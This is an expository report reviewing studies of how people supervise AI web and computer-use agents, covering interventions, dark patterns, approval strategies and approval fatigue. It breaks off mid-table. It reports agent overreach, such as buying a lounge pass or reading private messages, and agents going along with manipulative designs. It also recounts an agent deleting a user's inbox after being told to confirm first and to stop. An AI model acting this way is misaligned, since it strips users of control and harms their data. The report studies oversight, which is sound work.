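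People sometimes step in because they discover a preference midway, even though the agent has made no error. For example, someone asks for two museum tickets, sees that the afternoon slots are half empty and decides to go after lunch. *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) includes travel planning as a test task because people often leave constraints and tastes out of their first request. Participants also worked with an agent on the related-work section of a research paper, which discusses earlier studies. Many had firm views about how to organise the papers and ended up giving instructions step by step. They rated the experience 3.06 out of 5, the lowest of the study's three tasks.

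The intervention rate is hard to use as a measure of the agent's mistakes, because people also step in when they work out what they want partway through a task. Two people could supervise identical, flawless runs and step in at different rates because only one of them knew what they wanted at the start.

The remaining reason people step in is that the agent gets stuck on a page. Huq and colleagues saw more interventions on pages with unusual layouts or a confusing number of elements. In one example, the agent opened a website's list of forums but could not find the one called "space". The person opened it and handed back control, and the agent then found the right post and its comments without further help.

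GPT-4o was far less capable than the agents of late 2026. Better agents should make fewer visible errors and get stuck on fewer pages, but users' changes of mind are less likely to disappear. If so, a growing share of interventions will come from users revising their requests, and the raw number of interventions will be an even worse measure of how well users catch mistakes.

### What human steps add to success

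In their 2025 test of CowPilot, Huq and colleagues compared an agent working alone, a person working alone and the two together. Three of the researchers acted as users on 27 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark that runs its own copies of shopping, forum and other websites. The agent used either GPT-4o or a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B.

| Average per task | Success | Agent steps | Human steps | Interventions | Successes the agent finished |
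|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 5.48 | 0 | 0 | 48% |
| GPT-4o with a person | 95% | 6.36 | 1.14 | 0.73 | 52% |
| Llama alone | 4% | 7.00 | 0 | 0 | 4% |
| Llama with a person | 81% | 4.77 | 4.15 | 1.15 | 5% |
| Person alone | 89% | 0 | 9.93 | – | – |

With GPT-4o, a person doubled the success rate by taking slightly more than one step per task. That was 15 percent of the steps, close to the share CowCorpus participants took on their own tasks. A person working alone needed almost ten steps, so the agent saved nearly nine, although the person still had to watch it work.

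The last column shows the percentage of tasks that succeeded with the agent taking the final step, including those where the person had already stepped in to help. With GPT-4o, that was 52 percent. The person successfully finished another 43 percent of tasks, nearly half of all the successes.

These results come from nearly ideal supervisors. The three users were among the people who built or studied the system, and they watched every step of benchmark tasks that had definite answers. The researchers also acknowledge that the order of the conditions may have affected the comparison, since someone who has already seen a task knows where the agent is likely to go wrong. The combination's lead over people working alone is particularly small. If each user did all 27 tasks, the difference between 95 and 89 percent is about five runs out of 81. The jump from 48 to 95 percent is much too large to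 dismiss in the same way.

Results with the weaker model, Llama, give early evidence that people adjust their supervision to the agent's reliability. Working alone, Llama failed 96 percent of the time and succeeded about a twelfth as often as GPT-4o. Users took 3.6 times as many steps themselves with Llama, but made only 1.6 times as many interventions. These users adjusted mostly by keeping control longer, taking about 3.6 steps per intervention compared with 1.6 for GPT-4o. Llama failed so often, however, that its unreliability was easy to notice.

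With Llama, a weak agent, people succeeded on 81 percent of tasks, compared with 89 percent when they worked alone. But they took fewer than half as many steps with Llama as they did alone.

In Collaborative Gym, Shao and colleagues recruited a larger and less expert group of 99 people with relevant knowledge or a practical need, and recorded 150 sessions with an agent based on GPT-4o. The agent searched for information, ran code and edited a shared document, so the results apply more to supervised work in general than to clicking through websites. After each session, the person compared the joint result with one that a similar agent had produced alone from the original request.

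| | Travel plan | Data analysis | Related-work section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint result preferred | 86% | 74% | 66% |
| 95% confidence interval | 76–96% | 62–86% | 53–79% |
| Share of user actions taken directly in the workspace | 24% | 21% | 32% |
| Satisfaction with the process (1–5) | 3.78 | 4.06 | 3.06 |

People preferred the joint result to the agent's solo work on all three tasks, though only narrowly on the related-work section. But they were judging work they had helped produce. The joint version also drew on more information, because the agent working alone never learned what the person wanted beyond the first request. The 86 percent win rate for travel plans therefore reflects the benefits of both catching mistakes and explaining more clearly what they wanted.

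How people intervene depends on the interface. In CowPilot, a person who disagrees with the agent has to take over. Collaborative Gym has a chat panel beside the shared workspace, and people took only a fifth to a third of their actions in the workspace itself. In most of the rest, they told the agent what to do. These shares aren't comparable with intensity in CowCorpus, which includes the agent's steps as well as the person's in the denominator.

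Shao and colleagues found communication failures in 65 percent of the sessions, such as an agent giving no progress updates or summarising its own work inadequately. In 40 percent, the agent lost track of the situation, for instance by repeating a question the user had already answered. An agent can also repeat a mistake after the user has clearly explained the correction.

Stepping in also takes time that the agent could spend on the task. In a separate experiment, Shao and colleagues had a language model play the user and limited each run to 30 steps. GPT-4o completed 87 percent of travel plans alone and 74 percent with the simulated user. The finished plans were better with the simulated user, scoring 0.67 out of 1 compared with 0.59. In the sessions with real people, every task was finished, which the researchers attribute to the participants' persistence.

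Shao and colleagues hired professional travel planners and data analysts to compare the ordinary system, which let people interrupt at any time, with a version that made the person and the agent take turns. For each task, the ordinary system was preferred in 14 of the 20 comparisons, a result that chance alone could produce fairly easily. Satisfaction was also higher without turns, at 3.95 compared with 3.55 for travel planning and 4.25 compared with 3.55 for data analysis. The finished work scored only slightly higher without turns, at 0.84 compared with 0.81 for the travel plans and 0.81 compared with 0.79 for the analyses.

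## Do people who watch an agent catch it being manipulated?

People who watch an agent often don't notice that it is being manipulated. They stop it when it does something that surprises them, which protects them from some manipulative pages, though they may never realise the pages were manipulative. Watching helps much less when the manipulation looks like normal website behaviour.

Shops and social networks have long used dark patterns, interface designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make. For example, a checkout page may add insurance to the order unless the customer unticks a box. An agent that leaves the box ticked gets no error message, and its supervisor sees an ordinary checkout. Such cases don't appear in intervention logs, so researchers have to plant the manipulation themselves to study it.

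In a two-phase study in 2025, sixteen researchers, including Zhiping Zhang and Tianshi Li of Northeastern University, examined whether people who watch an agent catch it being manipulated. The first phase tested agents alone, and the second compared people working alone with people supervising an agent. Tran describes the study in an article for the university, *Dark patterns have long manipulated human behavior online*.

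### Six agents without a supervisor

The Northeastern team built 16 websites modeled on services such as Amazon, Instagram and YouTube. Each site contained one dark pattern and came with an ordinary task, such as buying paper towels or subscribing to a video creator. The team tested six agents. Four were general language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0) that operated a browser through added software, and the other two were Anthropic's computer-use agent and OpenAI's Operator.

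All six agents resisted the designs that work on emotions or social pressure, such as countdown timers, low-stock warnings and a cancellation button that read "Yes, I am cold-blooded". But they seldom showed that they recognised them. No agent identified a dark pattern in its stated reasons in more than six of the 16 tasks, and most did so in three or four. GPT-4o, for example, passed over a product with emotional sales copy and said it was "selecting the first item with a reasonable price".

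The agents avoided the manipulation without being aware of it, and the scoring rules made this easy. In several shopping tasks, an agent was counted as avoiding the dark pattern if it bought any product other than the one with the manipulative label. An agent that always picks the cheapest item could pass without any defence against manipulation, but it would fail whenever the cheapest item had the label.

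Some agents noticed a manipulative design and still went along with it. Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3 both noted a pre-ticked box for agreeing to data sharing but left it ticked because the task did not require them to touch it. Claude 3.7 also saw an unexpected extra item in its shopping cart and checked out anyway. Operator's stated reasons are especially weak evidence, because it gave them only after the task, when the researchers asked.

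Operator did best, avoiding 11 of the 16 designs and stopping to ask the user about the other five. All four general models left the pre-ticked box ticked. The published results give one outcome for each agent on each design, so another run might have gone differently.

### Supervising a recording

For the second phase, the team recruited 22 people through social media and word of mouth. Their average age was about 31, and all but one had a university degree. Each person did eight of the errands alone and supervised Operator on the other eight, in a varied order. They used invented personal details, so their own data and money were not at risk.

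Participants watched recordings of Operator instead of supervising a live agent. The recordings showed its text commentary in one panel and its browser in another. Pausing the recording stood in for a confirmation request. Letting it play counted as approval, and skipping it counted as disagreement. Unlike CowPilot users, participants could not take over to untick a box, and they could not tell Operator to choose another product.

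The recordings removed long waits and gave every participant the same behaviour to judge. They also made supervision easier in one respect, because participants had no other work to do. In ordinary use, many people would have switched to another tab, as the studies of waiting found.

| Dark pattern | What the page did | Avoided alone | Avoided supervising | Operator by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
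| Bad default | Pre-ticked a box agreeing to data sharing | 33% | 80% | Asked |
| Trick question | Worded the data-sharing box confusingly | 45% | 82% | Asked |
| Forced disclosure | Made data sharing a condition of subscribing | 25% | 50% | Asked |
| Hidden information | Put a data-sharing clause deep in the terms | 20% | 33% | Asked |
| Forced registration | Demanded an account before commenting | 40% | 25% | Asked |
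| Hidden extra item | Added a product to the cart | 70% | 100% | Avoided |
| Nagging | Kept asking for the user's location | 83% | 100% | Avoided |
| Social proof | Advertised a product's recent sales | 100% | 91% | Avoided |

Averaged over all 16 designs, people avoided the manipulation 72 percent of the time when working alone and 85 percent when supervising the agent. By the researchers' own figures, avoidance improved in ten designs, stayed at 100 percent in four, and got worse in two, forced registration and social proof. The researchers nevertheless write that people supervising the agent were less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 tasks. Tran makes the opposite mistake, reporting that people fell for dark patterns "even more often" when supervising, which is true only of the two designs that got worse.

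The results for any single design are weak, because each participant encountered it only once, either alone or as a supervisor. The percentages fit groups of ten to twelve people, which would mean that 4 of 12 people avoided the bad default alone and 8 of 10 did so when supervising. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.04 for this difference. One such result among 16 comparisons would not be surprising even if supervision had no effect. The drop for forced registration, from 4 of 10 to 3 of 12, could very easily be due to chance.

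From the second task on, participants also had a reason to look for deception. The researchers did not tell them at the start that the study was about dark patterns, but a questionnaire after each task defined deceptive design and asked whether they had seen any. Unsuspecting users would probably do worse, whether doing the task themselves or supervising an agent.

### How much of the improvement came from Operator?

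A supervised result can be good because the agent behaved well or because the person rescued it. For a given design, let a be the chance that the agent avoids the manipulation, u the chance that the supervisor overturns a good choice, and r the chance that the supervisor corrects a bad one. The chance that the pair avoids it is then

S = a(1 − u) + (1 − a)r

If the agent always avoids the manipulation, a equals 1 and the second term disappears. S then depends only on how often supervisors spoil a good result, so it doesn't measure r, their ability to catch a bad one.

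Eleven of the 16 designs come close to this case, because Operator had avoided them by itself. On those designs, people averaged 90 percent alone and 98 percent as supervisors. If the recordings showed the same behaviour as the first phase, a supervisor who never intervened would have scored 100 percent, so the improvement came from Operator. Supervisors occasionally made the outcome worse. For example, one disagreed with the agent's choice and relied on a popularity cue instead.

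The other five designs are better evidence about people, because Operator left the decision to them. Average avoidance on these rose from 33 percent without supervision to 54 percent with it, so people still made the protective choice only about half the time. Participants almost always examined an action when the agent explicitly asked about it, so some of the improvement probably came from Operator stopping at the right moment.

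The researchers picked Operator because it was the strongest agent in the first phase. They wanted to study supervision itself, and a weak agent's obvious mistakes might have made supervisors look useful. But this choice also removed most of the mistakes a supervisor is there to catch. The study does not show what people would have done with an agent like Claude 3.7, which left the box ticked and carried on without asking.

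### Stopping the agent without spotting the trick

Supervisors avoided more manipulation but reported noticing slightly less of it. When asked whether they had noticed deceptive design in the task, people answered "no" 66 percent of the time after supervising and 59 percent after working alone. With 22 people doing eight tasks in each condition, the seven-point difference could be due to chance.

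People's explanations for avoiding a dark pattern are stronger evidence. When the researchers sorted these into categories, recognising that the site meant to deceive them came up 22 times among people working alone. The list for supervisors has no matching category, but it includes 17 instances in which a supervisor avoided a dark pattern without noticing it, because of the pace of the recording or the limited view of the page.

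People can avoid a trick they haven't noticed by stopping the agent for another reason. Supervisors mostly accepted what Operator did until something unexpected happened, and then often ended the task. For example, some objected when it didn't scroll through the terms and conditions, and ending the task then protected them from a data-sharing clause they had never read.

The scoring rewarded this caution. With forced disclosure, forced registration and hidden information, participants could avoid the manipulation only by abandoning the errand, so someone who did that for every recording would have scored perfectly on these three designs without reading anything. Participants also lost nothing by abandoning the errand, whereas a real user who stopped the agent would still need to buy paper towels.

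People stop the agent when something surprises them, which also helps explain why supervision did so little against forced registration, since a demand to create an account is not surprising. One participant said that some websites "require you to create login credentials in order to post". Not everyone who accepted such a demand was necessarily manipulated. Some participants did not mind disclosing their data, and a person who wants to comment may reasonably decide that an account is worth the trouble.

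The researchers call the loss of awareness attentional tunnelling. Supervisors focused on the path the agent had chosen and saw little of the page around it. Four participants admitted they had looked only at the product Operator selected. Two inspected the one settings tab it opened and missed the clutter in the others. Another participant said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones."

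Tunnelling does little harm when the manipulation is attached to a product the agent has already passed over. It does more harm by stopping people from making their own comparisons. One participant accepted the trash bags Operator had picked, then looked at the website again and decided they might be too small. The site's dark pattern, advertising made to look like ordinary search results, had nothing to do with the size of the bags.

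The two-panel display made it harder to watch the page. Eight participants described switching between the commentary and the browser, and they often missed actions because the screen changed quickly. Thirteen had to guess why Operator had made a choice, and one assumed it had picked the cheapest product. Working out what the agent was doing left people with less attention for the website.

People working alone also missed manipulation, because they skimmed for anything that "jumps out" and agreed to terms out of habit. But 70 percent noticed and removed the extra item in the cart, since they knew they had meant to buy only one. A visible mismatch with the request is much easier to catch than a clause in terms that people often don't read.

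### People and agents miss the same things

Supervision works best when the person and the agent have different weaknesses. *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) found that the weaknesses of people and agents overlap. The researchers used a browser extension to insert dark patterns into 55 real consumer websites as people and agents used them. They built 313 tasks this way and tested 29 people and five agents, each working alone. Most of the people did not realise that the researchers had added anything.

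In SusBench, which used live websites, people and agents both avoided preselected options, trick wording and hidden information less than half the time. Both avoided more obvious designs, such as guilt-inducing buttons and fake social proof, more than 85 percent of the time. These results agree well with the Northeastern study, except that SusBench participants usually avoided forced action, a category that includes compulsory registration. The two studies may have counted avoidance differently, since the Northeastern team gave credit only for giving up on the task.

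An example shows how much this overlap matters. Suppose half of all manipulative pages are obvious and half are subtle. The agent falls for 10 percent of the obvious ones and 60 percent of the subtle ones, and the supervisor misses the same shares. Each therefore fails 35 percent of the time on average. Multiplying those averages gives 12 percent as the share of manipulations that get past both, but the correct figure is (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.6) ÷ 2, or about 19 percent, and nearly all of those are subtle. This calculation still assumes that the two fail independently on each kind of page, which attentional tunnelling makes doubtful.

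Other results suggest that people could still help agents a good deal with manipulation. *How Dark Patterns Manipulate Web Agents* introduces DECEPTICON, a set of 700 web tasks with dark patterns. These patterns steered leading agents to the bad outcome in more than 70 percent of tasks, compared with an average of 31 percent for people. Larger models and models that reasoned for longer were more susceptible, so a more capable agent does not necessarily need less supervision on manipulative pages. Operator, however, did better than the Northeastern participants did alone, perhaps because OpenAI had built it to ask before sensitive actions.

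Neither SusBench nor DECEPTICON had people supervise an agent. People working alone succeeded 69 percent of the time, but they would do worse as supervisors if watching an agent led them to read less of the page.

### Supervising a live agent

Giving people a live agent with real controls does not clearly solve the problem. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 48 people on the live web. It found that the form of supervision affected how often people encountered problematic actions more reliably than it affected whether they could correct those actions.

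*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger live experiment in which 303 people worked with assistants based on GPT-4o. Each person did three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, planning a trip or answering email. In every task, the researchers had tampered with the assistant's information, memory or tools so that it gave the user a distorted result or acted against the user's interests. The assistants worked through a chat window and software tools, so they were not computer-use agents.

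The researchers compared three warnings: a notice at the start, a small reminder beside every answer, and an alert that interrupted the work when the assistant produced something suspicious. Afterwards, they asked whether participants had noticed anything unusual and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

| Warning | Noticed anything unusual | Correctly identified the manipulation |
|---|---|---|
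| Notice at the start | 8.6% | 2.7% |
| Alert that interrupts | 25.0% | 17.2% |

With the constant reminder, 20 percent of people noticed something. The results for the alert are the most discouraging, because three quarters of people still reported nothing unusual even though the alert appeared at the suspicious answer and they had to acknowledge it.

The paper is inconsistent about what these percentages measure. It describes 8.6 percent as a share of participants, but elsewhere reports that 85 of the 303 participants, or 28 percent, perceived an attack. Most likely, the lower figures are rates per task and the higher one counts anyone who noticed something in at least one of their three tasks. The group sizes don't match either. The method description lists 101, 103 and 99 people for the three warnings, while the results list 183, 60 and 60. These discrepancies leave the exact effect of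 each warning uncertain, though the low rate of detection is clear enough.

Li and colleagues blame what they call task-focused tunnelling, in which people become so absorbed in the job that they have no attention left for security. One participant missed the warnings while "more focused on solving problems", and only 24 percent remembered seeing the notice at the start. The effect was similar among the Northeastern participants, though they had been following the agent too closely to see the rest of the page, whereas Li's participants were busy with the task itself.

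People's confidence in their own vigilance did not predict how well they did. Those who had rated themselves confident at spotting AI problems caught manipulation 8.0 percent of the time, compared with 8.9 percent for the less confident. With the basic notice, technical experts caught it slightly less often than other users (6.8 percent versus 9.6 percent). The paper calls this an "expert's paradox", but the difference amounts to only a few people.

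The interrupting alert helped most when people could easily check the answer. Detection rose from 6 to 40 percent for cover letters and from 10 to 50 percent for web searches. It rose to only 15 percent for trips (from 8) and email (from 9), where people had to compare itineraries or work out whether a message was genuine.

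## Is it safer to approve the plan, each step or only risky actions?

Approving the plan looks safer than approving each step or only risky actions, because fewer problems seem to arise while the agent runs. But the main evidence is one experiment with 48 people, and plans did less to help them stop a problem once it had started.

In that experiment, reported in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (April 2026), Chen and colleagues compared four strategies for supervising an agent on the live web. Earlier studies had mostly tested one control at a time, such as a plan editor or a pause button. The researchers describe each strategy by how the person and the agent divide the work, including who leads, and by the level at which the person gets involved.

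In the museum errand, a user who approves the plan can rule out a reseller, but the plan can't cover a pre-ticked insurance box on a checkout page the agent hasn't opened yet. A user who approves each step will reach that page, but only after approving every click on the way. Most of those clicks are on buttons like "Continue", and the one that accepts the insurance looks the same as the rest. A user who approves only risky actions may see nothing until the agent is about to pay, when tickets for the wrong Saturday may already be in the cart.

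The agent leads in all three cases, and the person approves. The person can also make some of the decisions, for instance by choosing the time slot and leaving the rest of the errand to the agent.

### Preventing problems and stopping them

In the live-web experiment, agents took problematic actions less often under plan-based strategies, but people's success at stopping such actions once they were visible did not improve as much. A plan probably helps because it makes people spell out constraints that the agent would otherwise have to guess.

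Prevention and rescue combine into a harm rate, the share of runs in which a problematic action goes through:

harm rate = p × (1 − s)

The harm rate is p × (1 − s), where p is how often a problematic action occurs and s is how often the person stops it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that problems occur in 80 percent of runs without a plan and 50 percent with one, and that people stop 30 percent of them either way. Harm then occurs in 0.8 × 0.7 = 56 percent of runs without a plan and 0.5 × 0.7 = 35 percent with one. To reach 35 percent without a plan, people would have to stop about 56 percent of problems instead of 30 percent. The formula assumes at most one problem per run; if there are two, the person has to stop both to prevent harm.

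The success rate s is a poor way to compare strategies because it covers only the problems that are left. Plan review tends to remove problems that a person can foresee, such as a reseller, and leave those that no plan would reveal. In another invented example, 100 runs without plan review contain 40 foreseeable problems and 40 hidden ones, each in a separate run. Plan review removes 30 of the foreseeable ones. With or without plan review, people stop half of the foreseeable problems they meet and a tenth of the hidden ones.

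| Invented numbers, per 100 runs | Without plan review | With plan review |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable problems that occur | 40 | 10 |
| Hidden problems that occur | 40 | 40 |
| Problems people stop | 20 + 4 = 24 | 5 + 4 = 9 |
| Success rate | 30% | 18% |
| Problems that go through | 56 | 41 |

People are equally alert with and without plan review. With it, their success rate falls from 30 to 18 percent but fewer problems get through, so a designer who looked only at the success rate would mistakenly remove plan review.

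The sample is also selected in another way, because Chen and colleagues measured success only after a problematic action had become visible. If v is the share of problems that become visible, the harm rate is p × (1 − v × s). People who see half of the problems and stop 30 percent of those stop only 15 percent of all problems. A strategy that hides most of the agent's work could therefore have a good success rate and still be dangerous.

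People may see a problem without recognizing it as one. The study's qualitative findings suggest that whether people stepped in depended on whether a risky moment seemed to need judgment, as well as on which controls they had. A pause button is little use to someone who thinks the action is routine. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), in which people supervised recordings of Operator, one participant treated a demand to create an account as a routine step.

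No strategy was best on every questionnaire measure. A sample of 48 people is small for comparing four strategies, and especially small for measuring rescues, because that measure includes only runs in which a problem was visible.

### Every action, or only the flagged ones?

The argument for approving every step is that it stops one error from leading to others. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, accept that argument but call the overhead tedious. A separate experiment gives some idea of how much protection step-by-step approval provides.

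In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, which included email, a calendar and a trip to the airport. Eleven actions were needed to do what the user had asked. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond the request, for example by buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

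One group approved or denied every action. Another decided only on the ten actions that a language model had flagged, which included all seven cases of overreach. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

| | Every action | Flagged actions | Own rules |
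|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who approved every action blocked a larger share of overreach than those who saw only flagged actions, by 5.7 percentage points, but the difference could easily be chance. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −3 to 14 points if every decision is independent, and it is probably wider because each person made seven of the decisions. All three groups allowed nearly all the necessary actions.

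Removing eight requests saved only 22 seconds, less than three seconds per request, while people took about 12 seconds over each request that remained. They had probably been approving the harmless actions quickly and spending most of their time on the doubtful ones, so a filter that removes the easy decisions reduces the work by a smaller share than it reduces the number of requests.

The experiment also tested the filter under favorable conditions, because the model caught all of the overreach. In a separate test, Yan found that a classifier that sorts an agent's tools by their consequences failed to stop 14 percent of the tools a "never" rule should have blocked. If the flagging model had missed the same share of overreach, which is only an assumption, the second group would have blocked about 46 percent of it. A risk filter also lets through choices that are safe but unwelcome, such as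 an inconvenient time slot.

Overreach in this experiment was not always harmful. Thirty of the 34 people asked to approve each action let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which many users would welcome. Excluding that call, people approved 32 percent of the overreach when they saw every action and 40 percent when they saw only flagged ones. About a third of each group let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet. The scenario was simulated, and people might guard their own files more carefully.

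### Why rules set in advance did not help

The group that set limits before the agent started, which seems similar to approving a plan, blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, it blocked 20.1 points less than the group that approved every action and 14.5 points less than the group that approved flagged actions. Only the 20.1-point difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

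The rules failed mainly because they left most decisions open. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and usually said yes when the assistant asked. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules.

Choosing "never" for private information would have blocked two cases of overreach and nothing useful, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". Their choice was reasonable because they could not know what would happen that day, but it postponed the decision until the middle of the day, when they faced a plausible request.

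The assistant asked these participants 56 times about overreach actions they had said beforehand it should never take, and they approved 24 of those requests. Yan can't explain why this group approved two thirds of the overreach it saw, compared with 40 percent in the group asked to approve every action. Part of the reason may be that "never" rules had already blocked some actions that people would have refused. But even with those automatic blocks counted, the group's overall result was the worst of the three.

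Yan added participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment. This was a flaw in the recruitment, but the results from the initial participants alone were similar.

A plan is more specific than a standing rule. A user who strikes a reseller from the plan has decided part of the task at hand, while one who chooses "ask" for all spending still has to decide on each purchase. People may also find it easier to object to a plan. Claude Code users, for example, reject far more of the agent's plans than of its individual actions.

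### Approval fatigue

Yan's sessions lasted about 11 minutes and had at most 18 requests, so they could show little approval fatigue. The clearest sign of it still comes from Anthropic's coding experiment, where people blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer's attention as a limited resource. In the model, sending a person too many actions to review can reduce safety because the reviewer gets tired. An attacker could exploit this by flooding the reviewer with requests. The result is theoretical and doesn't draw on observations of real reviewers, but Anthropic's figures allow a rough check.

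Suppose one system prompts for approval of every action, and by the time a dangerous command appears, people block only 5 percent of such commands. Another prompts rarely enough that people still block 17 percent of the dangerous commands they are shown, but its filter misses a fifth of dangerous commands. The second system stops about 14 percent (0.8 × 17). Its filter would have to miss around 70 percent before prompting for every action worked better. The miss rate is an assumption, and the decline in blocking might come from time spent working rather than from the prompts. In any case, both systems let through more than eight in ten dangerous commands.

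A filter also needs a definition of risk. *Oversight Has a Capacity* rejects the assumption that there is one correct answer to which actions are risky. If the paper is right, a filter that suits one person will prompt another for approval too often or too rarely, and higher benchmark accuracy won't fix that.

Badly placed requests use up attention as well. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) analysed posts by users of OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Some requests covered decisions the user had already approved, and others arrived where the user could not answer. The work of supervising made up 6.9 percent of reported effects when the agent had failed to respect something the user valued, compared with 2.2 percent when it had respected it. People who post about their agents may not be typical users.

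Agents sometimes act without asking for approval, even when the user has told them to ask. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but it started deleting messages from her real inbox and continued when she told it to stop. A permission check in the surrounding software can block an action even if the model ignores instructions in the chat.

### Taking part in decisions as the agent makes them

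When a person supervises by approval, the agent proposes actions and the person judges them. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, argue for involving people earlier and more actively. In their view, someone who reviews a finished spreadsheet has to do all the supervision at once, when the agent's earlier decisions are already hidden beneath later ones.

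Pista is an agent that works inside Microsoft Excel and runs on Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. Before it starts, it shows the user its planned actions and an editable list of decisions, such as how to treat missing values. At each step, the user sees the formula, an explanation and the cells affected, and can ask a question or change that step alone. If the change affects later steps, Pista redoes them in a new branch and keeps the original version for comparison.

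A step in Pista falls between a click and a plan in size. The agent pauses when it changes data or formulas, or when it makes a choice that later steps depend on, and it groups minor operations together. If one formula fills 500 cells, the user reviews one formula. The researchers chose this size after testing an earlier version with eight people, who found very small steps tedious and large ones hard to check. Five of the eight also hesitated to correct the agent because they couldn't predict what else would change, which is why Pista has branches.

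The main study had 16 participants aged 21 to 31, most of them graduate students. Each did one 15-minute financial task with Pista and another using the same agent without these features. That version just changed the spreadsheet and summarised what it had done.

| Average | Pista | Stripped-down agent |
|---|---|---|
| Task requirements met | 53% | 50% |
| Issues found per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
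| Words per prompt | 12.9 | 27.6 |
| Points made when explaining the agent's work | 4.38 | 2.94 |

Taking part barely changed the finished work. Each task had five requirements, so a difference of three percentage points is less than a sixth of one requirement. Using Pista, participants found about six more issues over all 16 sessions, but the researchers report no significance test, and the count includes issues that the tool pointed out. Sabouri and colleagues write that people caught errors they would have missed in a final review. Their evidence is mostly what participants said. One, for example, said they would never have thought to check a formatting decision without the walkthrough.

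There is better evidence that people understood more. Their explanations of the agent's work were significantly richer (p = 0.015), and 12 of the 16 felt more ownership of the result. Pista had shown them explanations at each step, so some of the difference may come from people repeating what they had just read. Even so, they knew what had happened in a spreadsheet they would be responsible for.

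Participants also trusted Pista more, which the researchers present as a route to well-calibrated trust. The results don't support this well, because the work was no better and nearly half of the requirements went unmet under both systems. One participant who trusted Pista more "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" when checking. If others reacted the same way, taking part in the work could make people less careful with an agent that is no more reliable.

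Pista's approach would also be difficult to apply to the web, because a web agent often can't undo a ticket purchase or a submitted form the way a spreadsheet can return to an earlier branch. Users would have to take part before each important action, which brings back the interruptions that make step-by-step approval tiring. Planning with the agent doesn't remove this need, since plausible but flawed plans easily mislead people, according to earlier research cited by Sabouri and colleagues.

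### Responsibility without the means to exercise it

All of these strategies rely on the user to catch the agent's mistakes. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that companies treat users as the safety mechanism without giving them the authority or resources to do the job. They quote OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT agent, in which the company told users "you're always in control" because they could approve actions, interrupt the agent or take over the browser.

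Passi and Singh argue that intervening is only one of four things supervision requires. A person also needs to know what the agent can and can't do, see what it is doing in a form they can interpret, and control what it is allowed to do. In the systems they examined, builders put most of their effort into intervention and some into control. They note that adding a confirmation prompt is easier than designing a usable account of the agent's work. Without that account, a user has to approve something they don't understand and may be blamed if it goes wrong. Passi and Singh borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

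The argument draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents, so it offers no direct evidence about people who supervise web agents. But one example shows what a usable account might look like. A researcher checked an analysis of walking fruit flies by plotting the positions of the left and right front legs. The two lines should alternate, and if they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. He can see at a glance whether to look further. For the museum errand, an approval request might similarly show the date, number of tickets and total price beside what the user asked for.

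The experiments support part of this argument. The live-web study also found that having controls was not enough. Yan's participants felt highly in control under all three arrangements, even though the group with its own rules blocked much less overreach, so feeling in control is weak evidence that a design protects people.

Yan's results also raise a difficulty for Passi and Singh. Participants had a plain description of each action, including the recipient or amount, and could refuse it. Those who decided on every action still approved 40 percent of the overreach. Some may not have minded the extra actions, and others may have clicked through because nothing was at stake in the simulation. Whatever the reason, better information and more authority would not have stopped all of these approvals.

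Passi and Singh want builders and the organisations that deploy agents to share the responsibility. Builders would let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it, and organisations would give supervisors time, training and the power to halt an agent. This arrangement suits an office or a laboratory better than a home, where someone buying museum tickets has no such organisation and depends entirely on the builder. Passi and Singh also accept that agents lose much of their value if people must review every action.

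*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which analyses users' accounts of agent failures, proposes organising supervision around the user's "mandate", meaning their expectations of how the agent should carry out the task. In the museum errand, the agent would stop before leaving the official website, going over $60 or choosing another day, however harmless the click looked. This would combine the limits a plan sets in advance with checks during the run. However, it would depend on the agent noticing when it departs from the mandate, and an agent that misread the calendar would not know that it had picked a Sunday.

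## Can people tell afterwards whether the agent got it right?

People often can't tell. Reviewers of a finished run accept many wrong answers, even with the full trace, the screenshots and a browser to check with. In two experiments, better displays of the agent's work saved time and raised people's confidence without clearly making their judgments more accurate.

The main evidence comes from three studies of Magentic-UI that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published in February 2026. Each had 12 participants who worked at a large technology firm and had some experience with agents, so they probably knew more about agents than most users. In the first study, eight of the 12 wanted to leave the agent running while they did something else and review its work later.

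### Three errands at once

Participants in the first study ran three tasks at once. They could edit the plan, take over the browser or try again, so the results measure what the person and the agent achieved together.

| Completed attempts | Right | Acceptable | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
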